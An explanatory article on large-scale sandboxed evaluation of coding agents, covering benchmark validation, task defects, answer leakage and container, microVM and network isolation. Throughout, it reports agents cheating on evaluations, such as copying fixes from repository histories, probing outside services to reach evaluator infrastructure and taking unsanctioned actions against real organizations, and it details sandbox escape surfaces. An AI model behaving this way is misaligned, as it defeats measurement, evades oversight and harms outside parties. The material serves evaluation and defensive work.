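# Large-scale sandboxed evaluation of coding agents

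## What a sandboxed evaluation consists of

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task over many steps, together with the program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. In a sandboxed evaluation, evaluators put an agent in an isolated computing environment (the sandbox), give it a task, leave it to work alone, and have another program check the result. They repeat this over dozens or thousands of tasks and report the share the agent got right. Developers use these scores to rank models, and according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the scores also inform the company's decisions about deployment and safety.

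Terminology varies across the field. A task consists of an instruction, a starting environment and a way of grading the result. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to verdict. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "trial" instead. The transcript, also called a "trace" or "trajectory", is the record of a run, including messages, visible reasoning, commands and their output. The grader is the program that decides whether the run passes. It is also called a "verifier" or "scorer"; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses "scorer" in *Inspect*, its open-source evaluation software. The harness, or scaffold, is the program around the model. Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness", but for the whole infrastructure that hands out tasks, records the runs and adds up the results.

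### The computing underneath

Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. A container is a group of programs that runs on a shared computer with its own files, network settings and limits on memory and processor time. It looks like a separate machine from inside, but its programs still use the host's kernel, the core of the host's operating system. Docker is a widely used tool for making containers. *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Docker sandbox as a "clean, self-contained environment sealed off from the real computer".

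A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and runs its own kernel. It needs more memory than a container and usually starts more slowly, but programs inside it do not interact directly with the host's kernel.

A Git repository is a project folder plus a database of every version the developers chose to record. Each recorded version, called a commit, is a snapshot of all the files with an author, a message and a pointer to the previous commit. Going back to an old commit changes the files in the folder but leaves the newer commits in the database (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*).

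A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of code with a known input and checks the output. Developers write these tests to catch their own mistakes, and a large project can have thousands.

### One run, from start to verdict

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a bug in its username check that allowed names to end with an invisible line break. The fix replaces one symbol in each of two text patterns with a stricter one. This bug became a task in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark (a standard set of tasks), and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces both the bug report and the fix. The agent gets the bug report and Django's code from before the fix.

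The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot access any of that code directly. The harness does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and the current folder, and the request itself, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run something, such as a search for the file that contains the username rule. If the model asks to run a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back.

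In a run on the Django task, the agent might search for the rule, open the file, change the two patterns, run the project's existing tests, read the output and stop. On harder tasks, it can make hundreds of these requests before it finishes. Each one lengthens the prompt, which may reach the limit of what the model can take in at once (its context window). Codex handles this by replacing the history with a shorter version. The loop ends when the model sends a reply that contains no request.

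The agent's work then goes to the grader. In SWE-bench, the submission is a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The grader applies it to the original code and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the username task, this group would include a test that a name ending in a line break is rejected. The second group passes both before and after a correct fix, and catches patches that break something else. The run passes only if every test passes.

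Grading does not depend on what the agent claims in its last message. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome to check is whether a reservation exists in the database. The tests examine only the finished code, not how the agent produced it, so they cannot show on their own whether the agent cheated. A run that the grader accepts is a pass, and a pass reached without cheating is a solve.

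### Where a wrong result can come from

Any of five parts of the setup can cause an agent to fail a run despite having the skill being tested, or to pass without having it.

A run can fail because the task is flawed. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that found a problem with tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it. If the tests look in one particular place, a correct script saved elsewhere fails. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model scores zero on a task over many runs, the cause is more likely a broken task than an incapable model.

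The grader can reject correct work because some tests require details that were not in the instruction. It can also accept partial fixes because other tests check too little.

Sandboxes differ in what software they contain and how much time and memory they allow. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page for the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. The Terminal-Bench team reran its tasks with ample resources to find settings that no longer affected the score. It settled on eight hours for every task, and the best models now rarely or never run out of time.

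The harness affects scores enough that Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for a model and harness together, never for the model alone. Some harnesses also adjust how much reasoning the model does, in ways an evaluator cannot see or correct. One remedy is to run every model in the same simple harness. The Terminal-Bench team wrote one called Terminus, whose only tool is an interactive terminal.

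The last part is the connection to the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers. Requests can fail, models can decline to answer, and replies can be cut off at a length limit. Refusals and cut-off replies make up most of the errors that remain in the current Terminal-Bench. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the length limit there, and the benchmark's team had not turned on a setting that allows longer replies, which might have helped. Gui repeated any run that stopped because of a connection error, a lack of memory or a crash. That seems right for connection errors, but less clearly so for memory failures, which the agent's own commands may have caused.

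### From GitHub issues to the command line

SWE-bench set the pattern for most later evaluations. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code. Users report bugs and request features there in "issues", and developers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of the change, and discarded every pull request for which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, each graded by tests that the project's own developers had written.

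For the first results, a search program picked out files that looked relevant and the model wrote a patch from them, so these were not really results for agents. The best model of the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that needed editing, it resolved only 4.8%.

In August 2024 OpenAI released a cleaned-up subset, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Scores on the subset rose from 40% to over 80% in about a year. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting them, because many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests and the models it checked had evidently been trained on some of the answers. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months,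 and in July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Scores on any of these three sets are best treated as historical.

Terminal-Bench, which a group led by Stanford and the Laude Institute launched in May 2025, kept the hidden tests but dropped the restriction to patches. Its tasks are things a person might do by typing commands, such as building the Linux kernel from source, configuring a network, or fitting a curve to laboratory measurements. People wrote the tasks by hand, and each came with its own Docker environment, a set of tests, and a solution that a person had verified. The grader checks what the agent leaves on the machine, such as a program, a database, or a trained model.

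The benchmark has changed a good deal since. The dates and task counts here follow Snorkel AI, one of its contributors.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, curated set |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New and much harder set |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks fewer, new time and memory limits |

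Saturation drove much of this, because a task no longer separates good models once nearly all of them pass it. The top score on version 2.1 had reached 87.64% by October 2026, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard. The Terminal-Bench team showed the effect of harder tasks by running the same models on versions 2.1 and 3.0. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, scored 83.8% and 78.9% on version 2.1. On version 3.0 they scored 33.8% and 21.1%, so the gap between them grew from about five percentage points to nearly thirteen.

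For version 4.0, the team counted a task as saturated only when every model of the latest generation solved it five times out of five. The team removed eight tasks. Two were saturated, two had solutions that had become public, two were tasks that models refused to do, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The best score on the remaining 66 is now 67.2%, by Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* results. That is about double the best score at the launch of version 3.0, but some of the rise may come from longer time limits and repairs to 19 tasks. Version 4.1 already exists, with the same tasks and updated graders.

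### What counts as cheating

The tests don't check how an agent reached its result, which leaves room for cheating. Two evaluators have published slightly different definitions of cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI defines it as an action outside the scope of the task or against its rules that the agent takes to reach a goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. AISI adds that the label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it defined cheating as improving performance in the evaluation by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints.

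AISI's definition of cheating depends on the agent's action and METR's on its score, so an agent that breaks a rule and gains nothing has cheated under AISI's definition but not under a literal reading of METR's. The difference is smaller in practice, because METR also refers to "cheating attempts" and by default marks them as failures. AISI's emphasis on scope makes sense because it was studying cybersecurity tasks, where the agent is supposed to break into a computer and the only question is whether it broke into the right one.

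Neither definition clearly covers a model that remembers the answer from its training data. Such a model breaks no rule and exploits no bug during the run, but its score still overstates its skill.

### The two aims of a sandbox

A strict sandbox protects both the outside world and the measurement from the agent. People tend to treat these as one goal, but a setup can achieve one and fail at the other.

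One of AISI's own evaluations shows why systems outside the sandbox need protection. A setup mistake had made a cybersecurity task impossible, but the agent kept trying and ran code on a service outside AISI's systems in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI writes that it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

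The measurement needs protecting because agents look for shortcuts even when they stay inside the sandbox. Every model in AISI's analysis attempted to cheat in some of its runs, and a successful shortcut produces a pass that doesn't show whether the agent can do the task.

Suppose evaluators run the username task in a container with no network connection. They copy in Django's full repository, go back to the commit just before the fix, and start the agent. The agent can't affect any other computer, so this setup meets the first aim. But the fix is a later commit, and it is still in the repository's database, inside the sandbox. An agent that finds and copies it will pass every hidden test without working out the solution itself.

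Agents have done much the same on a real benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Gui blocked the network too, and before any agent started, removed the later commits from each repository and purged their remaining data from the database.

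## Checking the tasks before any agent runs

Gui cleaned up the repositories before any agent started, when flaws in a task are easiest to fix. After the runs, it is hard to tell a broken task from a difficult one, or a task that accepts almost any answer from an easy one. The published checks are meant to catch both kinds of flaw. Evaluators run the grader on a known correct answer, on no answer at all, and ideally on answers that look right but are wrong. They also compare the instructions with what the tests require.

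### A known answer and an empty one

Most tasks come with a reference solution, called the "oracle" or "gold patch" in some benchmarks. The grader has to accept this solution. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the solution, the tests or the environment, and an agent's failure on that task means little. The grader also has to reject an empty submission, because a task that an agent can pass by doing nothing inflates every score.

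Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran both checks on Berth, a pool of 653 tasks, while building an evaluator for small coding agents. Of these tasks, 73 would not load in the harness. The grader accepted the reference patch on all 580 that did load, but it also accepted an empty patch on one, which Nguyen removed, leaving 579.

Nguyen repeated the controls when the setup changed, bringing the total to 2,494 gradings. More than a thousand combinations of task and control ran on at least two machines or versions of the sandbox software, and the verdict never changed. If an agent scores differently on two of those machines, the grader is probably not the cause. But the controls test only the grader, so, as Nguyen points out, they would not detect a different version of Python in the shell where the agent works.

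Some benchmarks check the environment and the bug separately. *SWE-Bench 5G* (2026), a set of telecom software tasks, groups its tests as SWE-bench does. Before the fix is applied, the existing tests must pass, which shows that the environment works, and the new tests must fail, which shows that the bug is present. Of 555 candidate tasks, 210 passed these checks and the earlier filters.

*FACET* (2026), a method for generating command-line tasks, runs each control in a fresh container so that nothing left over from one can affect the other. If a control fails, the procedure traces the fault to the instruction, environment, solution or grader, repairs it and runs everything again, for at most five rounds.

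*RoadmapBench* (2026), where an agent must take a project from one version to the next, adds trial runs with real models. A task stays only if the reference solution gets full marks, no faults in the task remain, and stronger and weaker models get distinguishable scores. The last condition makes the benchmark more useful for ranking models, but it makes the choice of tasks depend on which models were in the trial.

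Even a perfect result on both controls shows only that the tests and the reference solution are consistent with each other, and both can still be wrong. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a human review of 34 tasks drawn from a collection of existing benchmarks. The reviewers found one task with an incorrect reference answer and another whose grader gave inconsistent results. Running the reference solution once would not reliably catch either problem.

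### Wrong answers that look right

An empty submission is also not a very realistic wrong answer. Nguyen's small agent failed 3,212 runs on one machine. In 93% of them it submitted a patch that the tests rejected, and the other 7% ended with no patch. It matters most in practice that the tests reject plausible but wrong fixes, and running them on an empty patch doesn't check this.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, goes a little further. The agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, every test must pass on the real program and fail on a dummy one. Each test is checked separately, so one that always passes is caught even if the others are stricter. Vetto still found problems in the released tasks, including duplicate tests and ways to exploit the grading, and built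 its own set of 50 tasks with more checks. Vetto has an interest in finding fault with the original, but a dummy program is such a crude wrong answer that it probably wouldn't catch every problem.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggests hidden tests that check different values from the ones the agent can see, which would catch a program that returns memorized outputs instead of computing them. Evaluators can also have agents attack the tests to find weak ones. Published work uses this control less than the other two. Nguyen's controls and the validation steps of *SWE-Bench 5G* and *FACET* include no wrong answer except an empty one.

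### Tests that demand more than the instructions

In tasks taken from GitHub, the project's developers usually wrote the tests to go with one particular fix. The tests may call a new function by the name the developers gave it. If the instructions don't mention that name, an agent can write an equally good function under another name and fail.

Flawed tasks were common in SWE-bench Verified, even though three engineers had reviewed each task. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 59.4% of them were flawed. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests relied on function names that the instructions did not give, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The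 total may be higher because the audit left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) contains a checklist of such defects for a language model to apply to each task. Besides missing names, it covers:

- essential information that sits behind a link the issue does not quote
- issues that never state the expected behavior
- tests that can fail for reasons unrelated to the fix
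- tests that depend on unrelated changes in the reference patch
- domain knowledge that an agent could not infer from the repository.

One remedy is to write the missing details into the task. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) rewrote the original issues, added a list of requirements based on the tests, and specified the interfaces (classes and methods) that the tests expect. Even so, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

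The other remedy is to make the tests accept any correct solution. The Terminal-Bench maintainers more often edited the tests, whereas Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, mostly edited the instructions when it released a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues argue that telling the agent what the grader expects gives away part of the solution, while a more tolerant grader leaves the task as hard as its author intended. A tolerant grader is harder to get right, though, and some of the proposed fixes for Terminal-Bench only loosened a condition until the symptom went away.

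### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 audit

Before its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through more checks than most benchmarks, including human review, audits with language models and tests for exploits. Within months, its public trackers held more than 50 open reports of defective tasks. Buchanan and colleagues then built a process for reviewing all the tasks.

An evidence agent first gathers a task's files, transcripts of earlier runs and user complaints. An auditor agent looks for defects, labels the main one and proposes a repair. A verifier agent challenges that label, rebuilds the environment and reruns the reference solution. None of these agents can change the benchmark, because the maintainers decide which repairs to accept.

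The audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and some tasks had more than one:

- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed.
- Twelve had drifted, which means that something outside the task, such as a package or a website, had changed since release.
- Eight had environment problems, mostly too little time or memory for a correct solution to run reliably.

The project had already seen drift in the first version of Terminal-Bench, which included a task to download a YouTube video. The team noticed that a solution that worked one day might fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defenses against bots. Because of drift, a reference solution that passed at release may not pass six months later, so evaluators have to rerun it.

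To test whether agents could do this work themselves, Buchanan and colleagues had two strong coding agents label all 89 tasks independently. The agents agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Cheaper models agreed reasonably well on which tasks looked suspicious but poorly on which ones had drifted, so the process relies on rerunning the reference solution to detect drift.

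Measured against the final list of repairs, the process found 20 of the 28 defective tasks (71.4% recall) and raised 15 false alarms (57.1% precision). These figures may overstate its accuracy, since the process helped produce the list. It also flagged 14 of the 34 tasks from other benchmarks, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of those. The defects it missed included the wrong reference answer and the inconsistent grader. The process seems useful for deciding where people should look first, but not as a replacement for them.

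The maintainers released the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Anthropic's Claude Code harness with the Opus 4.6 model gained the most on the repaired version, 12.1 percentage points according to the Terminal-Bench release note, and climbed three places.

The order of the agents hardly changed between the two versions. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. The broad rankings on version 2.0 were therefore sound, but the scores and the comparisons between agents with similar scores were not. The defects also wasted money. In a conference abstract on the same audit, Buchanan, Linderman and Re report that 28.8% of the tokens in failed runs on the repaired tasks went to work that proved solvable in version 2.1.

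### Which way each error moves a score

Tests that reject correct work lower scores, and tests that accept wrong work raise them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had both kinds. These are some of the largest changes that Buchanan and colleagues measured, as average pass rates over all the agents:

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% | Tests |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% | Instructions, environment, tests, resources |
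| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% | Tests |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% | Instructions, tests |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% | Instructions, memory |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% | Reference solution |

The first task in the table asks for a single file that works as both a C program and a Python program. Agents had often written valid solutions that the tests rejected. The five tasks with large gains account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. In overfull-hbox, a typesetting task, a broken build had left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it credited outputs that the repaired grader rejects.

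The two errors can partly cancel out in an average, but they don't affect all agents equally. Rejecting correct work most hurts agents that produce a lot of it, and accepting wrong work helps agents that would otherwise fail, so both errors should make strong and weak agents look more alike than they are. The audit results loosely fit this, since most agents gained accuracy from the repairs while the two weakest lost it. Buchanan and colleagues attribute that to the difficulty of the repaired tasks, since 19 of the 28 were hard and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks. The gap between agents widened only slightly over the whole benchmark, with each extra point on version 2.0 corresponding to about 1.04 points on version 2.1.

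Undeserved passes are probably harder to find than undeserved failures, because users complain when a grader rejects their correct solution but few report a pass they did not earn. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect solutions.

### Repairs after release

Terminal-Bench 3.0 needed repairs within about a month. The Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks for version 4.0, roughly a quarter of the set. Users reported some of the faults, and the team found others in its own leaderboard runs. Some tasks gave inconsistent results, and others had instructions or graders that did not match the intended work. The team checked each report before changing anything.

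The eight tasks it removed couldn't be fixed that way. For example, a better grader can't make a public solution private again. It also can't stop a model from refusing a task, and a refusal depends more on the model's policy about what it will help with than on its skill.

When a benchmark keeps changing, it is hard to know which scores are comparable. Terminal-Bench now handles this with version numbers, as software projects do. The first number changes when the agent's side of the task changes, such as the instructions or resources, and everyone then has to run their agents again. The second changes when only the grader has changed, so evaluators can regrade old runs. A change in the third leaves old results valid. Version 4.1 updated the graders, so it requires only regrading.

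### How answers leak into a task

A task can pass all of these checks and still contain its own answer, as the Django repository did in its later commits. CAISI recommends removing Git histories and any other files that reveal the solution. When people discovered the same loophole in SWE-bench, they could assess its effect on the leaderboard because the project hosts logs and transcripts of submitted runs.

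Installed software can leak the answer in a similar way. Many of the projects in these benchmarks are also public packages, and a release from after the fix contains the fixed code. An evaluator may accidentally put a newer release in the sandbox, or the agent may install one during the run. *RoadmapBench* pins its environments to the old version of each project, which matters because the next version is the answer. CAISI found that agents in its evaluations used the internet mostly to install software, and it now runs coding evaluations fully offline.

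Published solutions are harder to deal with because other evaluators need the reference solution to run the controls. CAISI also found that AI reviewers judged transcripts more reliably when they had the intended solution. But a public solution can end up in training data, or an agent with internet access can find it. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request, or making it harder for automated tools to collect them.

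Removing material from the sandbox won't help if the answer was in the model's training data. Whale Alert reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini all reproduced exact fixes in OpenAI's audit of Verified.

Vetto argues that exposure matters less for ProgramBench. Models have probably seen the source code of many of its programs, but that doesn't mean they can reconstruct the code from a program's behavior. Vetto compares this to a known weakness of language models, which can learn that A is B but fail to recall that B is A. The argument is plausible, but it rests on this analogy, and Vetto doesn't measure how much the models remember.

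### Fresh and private tasks

The direct way to avoid contamination is to use tasks that the model cannot have seen. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that turned GitHub projects into more than 21,000 Python tasks. The project also runs a leaderboard and adds monthly batches of newer tasks collected after models' training cutoffs. The set had 860 tasks on Harbor Hub, a site for sharing benchmarks.

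Tasks that are new to this year's models may be in the training data of next year's. Scores from different months also come from different tasks, so a higher score may only mean that the month's tasks were easier. New tasks can also have the same defects as old ones, and Buchanan and colleagues note that refreshing a benchmark does not fix tasks that break after release.

Private tasks can stay unseen for longer if nobody leaks them, but outsiders can't check them or repeat the result. Nguyen had this problem with 70 development tasks from the competition that the evaluator was built for. The competition's rules forbid redistributing the tasks, so the released results identify them only by codes such as "dev-001". Readers can see which agent passed each task, but they can't check whether the task was fair.

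Outside checking can reveal many of a benchmark's defects. Half of the 28 defective tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had already appeared in Z.ai's work or in public reports before the audit found the rest. The owner of a private benchmark has to find all the defects without this help. CAISI describes a compromise in which the owner publishes data on a representative subset of the tasks and keeps the others hidden. Outsiders can then judge the general quality of the tasks, though defects in the hidden ones can still go unnoticed.

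### Tasks that nobody can solve

An unsolvable task can reward cheating, because cheating is the only way to pass it and a persistent agent may look for a way to cheat. If every agent fails the task, they all lose the same point and the ranking stays the same.

UK AISI saw this in the misconfigured cybersecurity task described earlier, where the agent persistently tried to cheat. METR investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident.

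Impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a separate case from the same month, in which agents under test took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. In others, agents behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed.

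AISI is now adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it in the intended way. A reference solution that passes in the same environment is good evidence that the task can be solved. But it would not have caught the mistake in AISI's prompts, because running one doesn't involve the prompt. Someone also has to check the exact instructions the agent will receive.

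## Isolating the agent

Evaluators have to decide what the agent can reach while it works. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes isolation along three axes: the tools the model has, the host computer the sandbox runs on, and the network.

### Choosing a level on each axis

Tool isolation limits which tools the model can call and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the agent's code from escaping onto the host or damaging it. Network isolation controls which other systems the agent can contact, including the internet. Evaluators set each separately, so an agent with a full command line can still work in a virtual machine with no network connection.

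A coding evaluation can't restrict the agent's tools much, since running commands is part of the skill being tested, so most of the isolation decisions are about the host and the network.

AISI published a protocol for choosing the level of isolation, and expects technical leads and the senior people responsible for an evaluation to decide case by case. It describes the aim as "matching containment to the risk of the work". When AISI released the toolkit, its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. It also runs evaluations that deliberately test whether an agent can escape, and these need stronger host isolation.

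The toolkit adds three kinds of sandbox to Inspect. Docker is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes, which starts and stops containers across many machines, suits larger or more complex environments. Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

METR's *Isolation Levels* describes the two levels of isolation METR offers its evaluators. At "standard", the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the files that come with each task determine its network access. At "strict", programs run without special privileges, and the sandbox normally doesn't share the host's kernel. The person launching the evaluation must also list everything the sandbox may contact, so a task's author can't open the network for convenience.

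METR recommends the strict setting for every evaluation that can use it, and reports that most tasks run unchanged. If one of the controls isn't available, the platform does not start the evaluation. This is a sensible default for large evaluations, where a missing control could easily go unnoticed. METR also points out that isolation limits where an agent can go but not what it does there, so for high-risk runs it suggests having a person approve tool calls as they happen.

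### Where the harness runs

Inspect keeps the harness outside the sandbox. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, the main evaluation process handles the model's tool calls, and only the resulting work, such as a shell command, happens inside, so the sandbox needs no connection to the model. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the same division, in which a trusted program makes all the calls to the model and the sandbox contains neither the model service's address nor a key for it. A future agent might still attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox, and AISI is considering how to defend against this.

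Many ready-made coding agents are harder to split up because their harnesses are designed to run commands on their own computer. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) puts the Codex harness in a Docker container, turns off Codex's own sandbox and approval prompts, and relies on the container instead. The harness still has to contact the model, so the container can connect to one proxy, which passes requests on to the model service. Evaluators have to guard this connection because it is the only opening in the container's network.

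### Containers, virtual machines and microVMs

Containers share the host's kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw may gain control of the host and every other sandbox on it. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the program control of only that machine's own kernel. To reach the host, the program must also break through the software that imitates the hardware.

A microVM is a virtual machine that emulates only the few devices most programs need. It starts faster and uses less memory than a full virtual machine. Another option is gVisor, a program that imitates a kernel and handles a container's kernel requests itself, so an exploit written for the host's kernel reaches the imitation instead.

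In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products on a single computer, each with its default settings. Three used microVMs, one used gVisor and one used containers. The comparison included 28 checks for host details that a program inside the sandbox could read.

| Type | Kernel that handles the agent's requests | Host details exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's own | 10 |
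| gVisor | An imitation running on the host | 2 |
| MicroVM | The microVM's own | 0 or 1 |

The container exposed the exact version of the host's kernel, along with its processor, memory and disk serial numbers. An attacker can use the kernel version to see which published flaws might work. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against reading the counts as a measure of how hard it is to escape. The one microVM leak came from a default setting that the operator can change, and the two gVisor leaks came from files that gVisor does not yet imitate. The comparison also included only one product each for containers and gVisor, so some of the differences may be specific to those products.

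The comparison assumes one operator running untrusted code on its own infrastructure. AISI's shorthand for this is T0.H2.N2, which gives one level each for tools, host and network. An evaluator who shares machines with other organizations would need different evidence.

A stronger type of sandbox can still have bugs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that products exposing less of the host's kernel did not always have fewer published escape flaws. A small interface limits what an attacker can try, but it can still contain mistakes. Some products included current versions of the underlying software, while one had not updated its version for at least 471 days. Regular updates may matter as much as the type of sandbox.

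Containers seem to slow agents down very little. Nguyen ran the same small agent on 24 tasks with and without them. Without a sandbox, the agent averaged 63 or 65 seconds per task, depending on how many ran at once. In containers, the average ranged from 58 to 83 seconds over four sets of runs. Two of those sets used the same version of the container setup and averaged 83 and 70 seconds, so any slowdown from the containers was too small to separate from ordinary variation. These times exclude starting the container and grading. The final version of the container setup finished 251 to 254 complete runs per hour on one workstation with eight jobs at a time.

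MicroVMs have several practical costs, which METR lists for its own platform:

- **Memory and processors.** A microVM gets a fixed amount and can't exceed it even briefly. A container can often borrow capacity that its neighbors aren't using.
- **First start.** Copying a large disk image to a new machine can take a few minutes, though later starts are normal.
- **Compatibility.** Programs built for 32-bit processors don't run by default, and some browsers fail because they can't create their own internal sandbox.
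- **Graphics processors.** None of METR's hardened options can give a sandbox a GPU.

Fixed memory is probably the largest of these drawbacks when there are thousands of runs. If each run needs 4 GiB at its peak, a thousand simultaneous microVMs need about 4,000 GiB, even if most of them use only 1 GiB at any moment. The slow first start matters more for benchmarks where each task has its own disk image, because a machine will keep getting new images.

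Extra monitoring can slow programs down more than the virtual machine does. One of METR's microVM setups records every program before letting it start. On half a processor, a loop that launched programs one after another started about 35 per second with recording and about 410 without it. When 64 such loops ran at once, the difference disappeared. Building software and running tests often involve starting many small programs, so this slowdown could affect a coding agent.

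On METR's platform, tasks that need a GPU have to run in an ordinary container, even at the strict setting. If they also run untrusted code, METR suggests compensating by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval or using separate machines.

### The final drydock-eval configuration

Nguyen describes the settings of a complete evaluator, drydock-eval, which runs a small Gemma model from Google on software bugs. Nguyen assumes the code the agent writes is hostile. It may try to read the host's files or other jobs, use the network, exhaust the computer's resources, fake its grade, or keep running after its job ends. Attacks on the kernel are outside this threat model. The settings below result from several rounds of attacks on earlier versions.

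| Setting | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A new container for each job | Keeps a job from reading or changing what another job left behind |
| No network | Prevents contact with other computers, including any that hold the answer |
| An unprivileged user with no "capabilities", the separate powers that Linux gives administrators | Keeps the agent's code from changing system settings or gaining control over other programs |
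| A seccomp filter, which blocks selected requests to the kernel | Reduces how much of the shared kernel the code can use |
| A read-only system | Keeps the agent from replacing installed programs |
| 2 processors and 10 GiB of memory | Keeps one job from starving the others |
| At most 4,096 processes | Stops a program that keeps launching copies of itself |
| Temporary storage with limits on total size and number of files | Gives the agent room to work without letting it fill the host's disk |

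The limit on the number of files is easy to overlook. A file system keeps a record for each file and can run out of records while it still has free space, so a program can prevent the creation of new files by making a huge number of tiny ones.

The container also needs a way to reach the model. Each job gets its own Unix socket, a connection between programs on the same computer that doesn't use the network. The socket leads to a forwarder outside the container, which accepts only requests for a chat reply. These requests can contain only text and a fixed list of fields, and must use an approved template, the pattern that turns messages into the model's input. The forwarder also limits their size and frequency. A model server may have functions besides generating text, and this filter keeps the agent from using them with the server's own access.

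Before any agent starts, drydock-eval checks eight hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. They cover the container image, the evaluator's code, its settings and the model files. If any hash doesn't match, the run doesn't start, so nobody can accidentally use a setup that differs from the tested one. Nguyen also checked what happens when the controlling program dies during a job. The container was gone within 149 seconds and sent no more requests to the model.

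Some weaknesses remain besides the shared kernel. User accounts inside the containers have the same user IDs as accounts on the host, which could make an escape more damaging. The code that reads the agent's requests runs in the trusted part of the system, so a bug there would be serious. A job can also slow others by using the shared model heavily, even while staying within its limits. Nguyen claims only that no tested attack by the stated adversary succeeded while all eight hashes matched.

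That seems adequate for a small model that solves about one task in five. It would be harder to justify for a leading model with strong cybersecurity skills, because kernel attacks become a realistic concern.

### Offline, allowlisted or open

Evaluators can block all network access, allow only a short list of addresses, or leave the network open. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* bases the choice on how often agents use the internet for legitimate and unwanted purposes, and on how much each kind of use affects the results.

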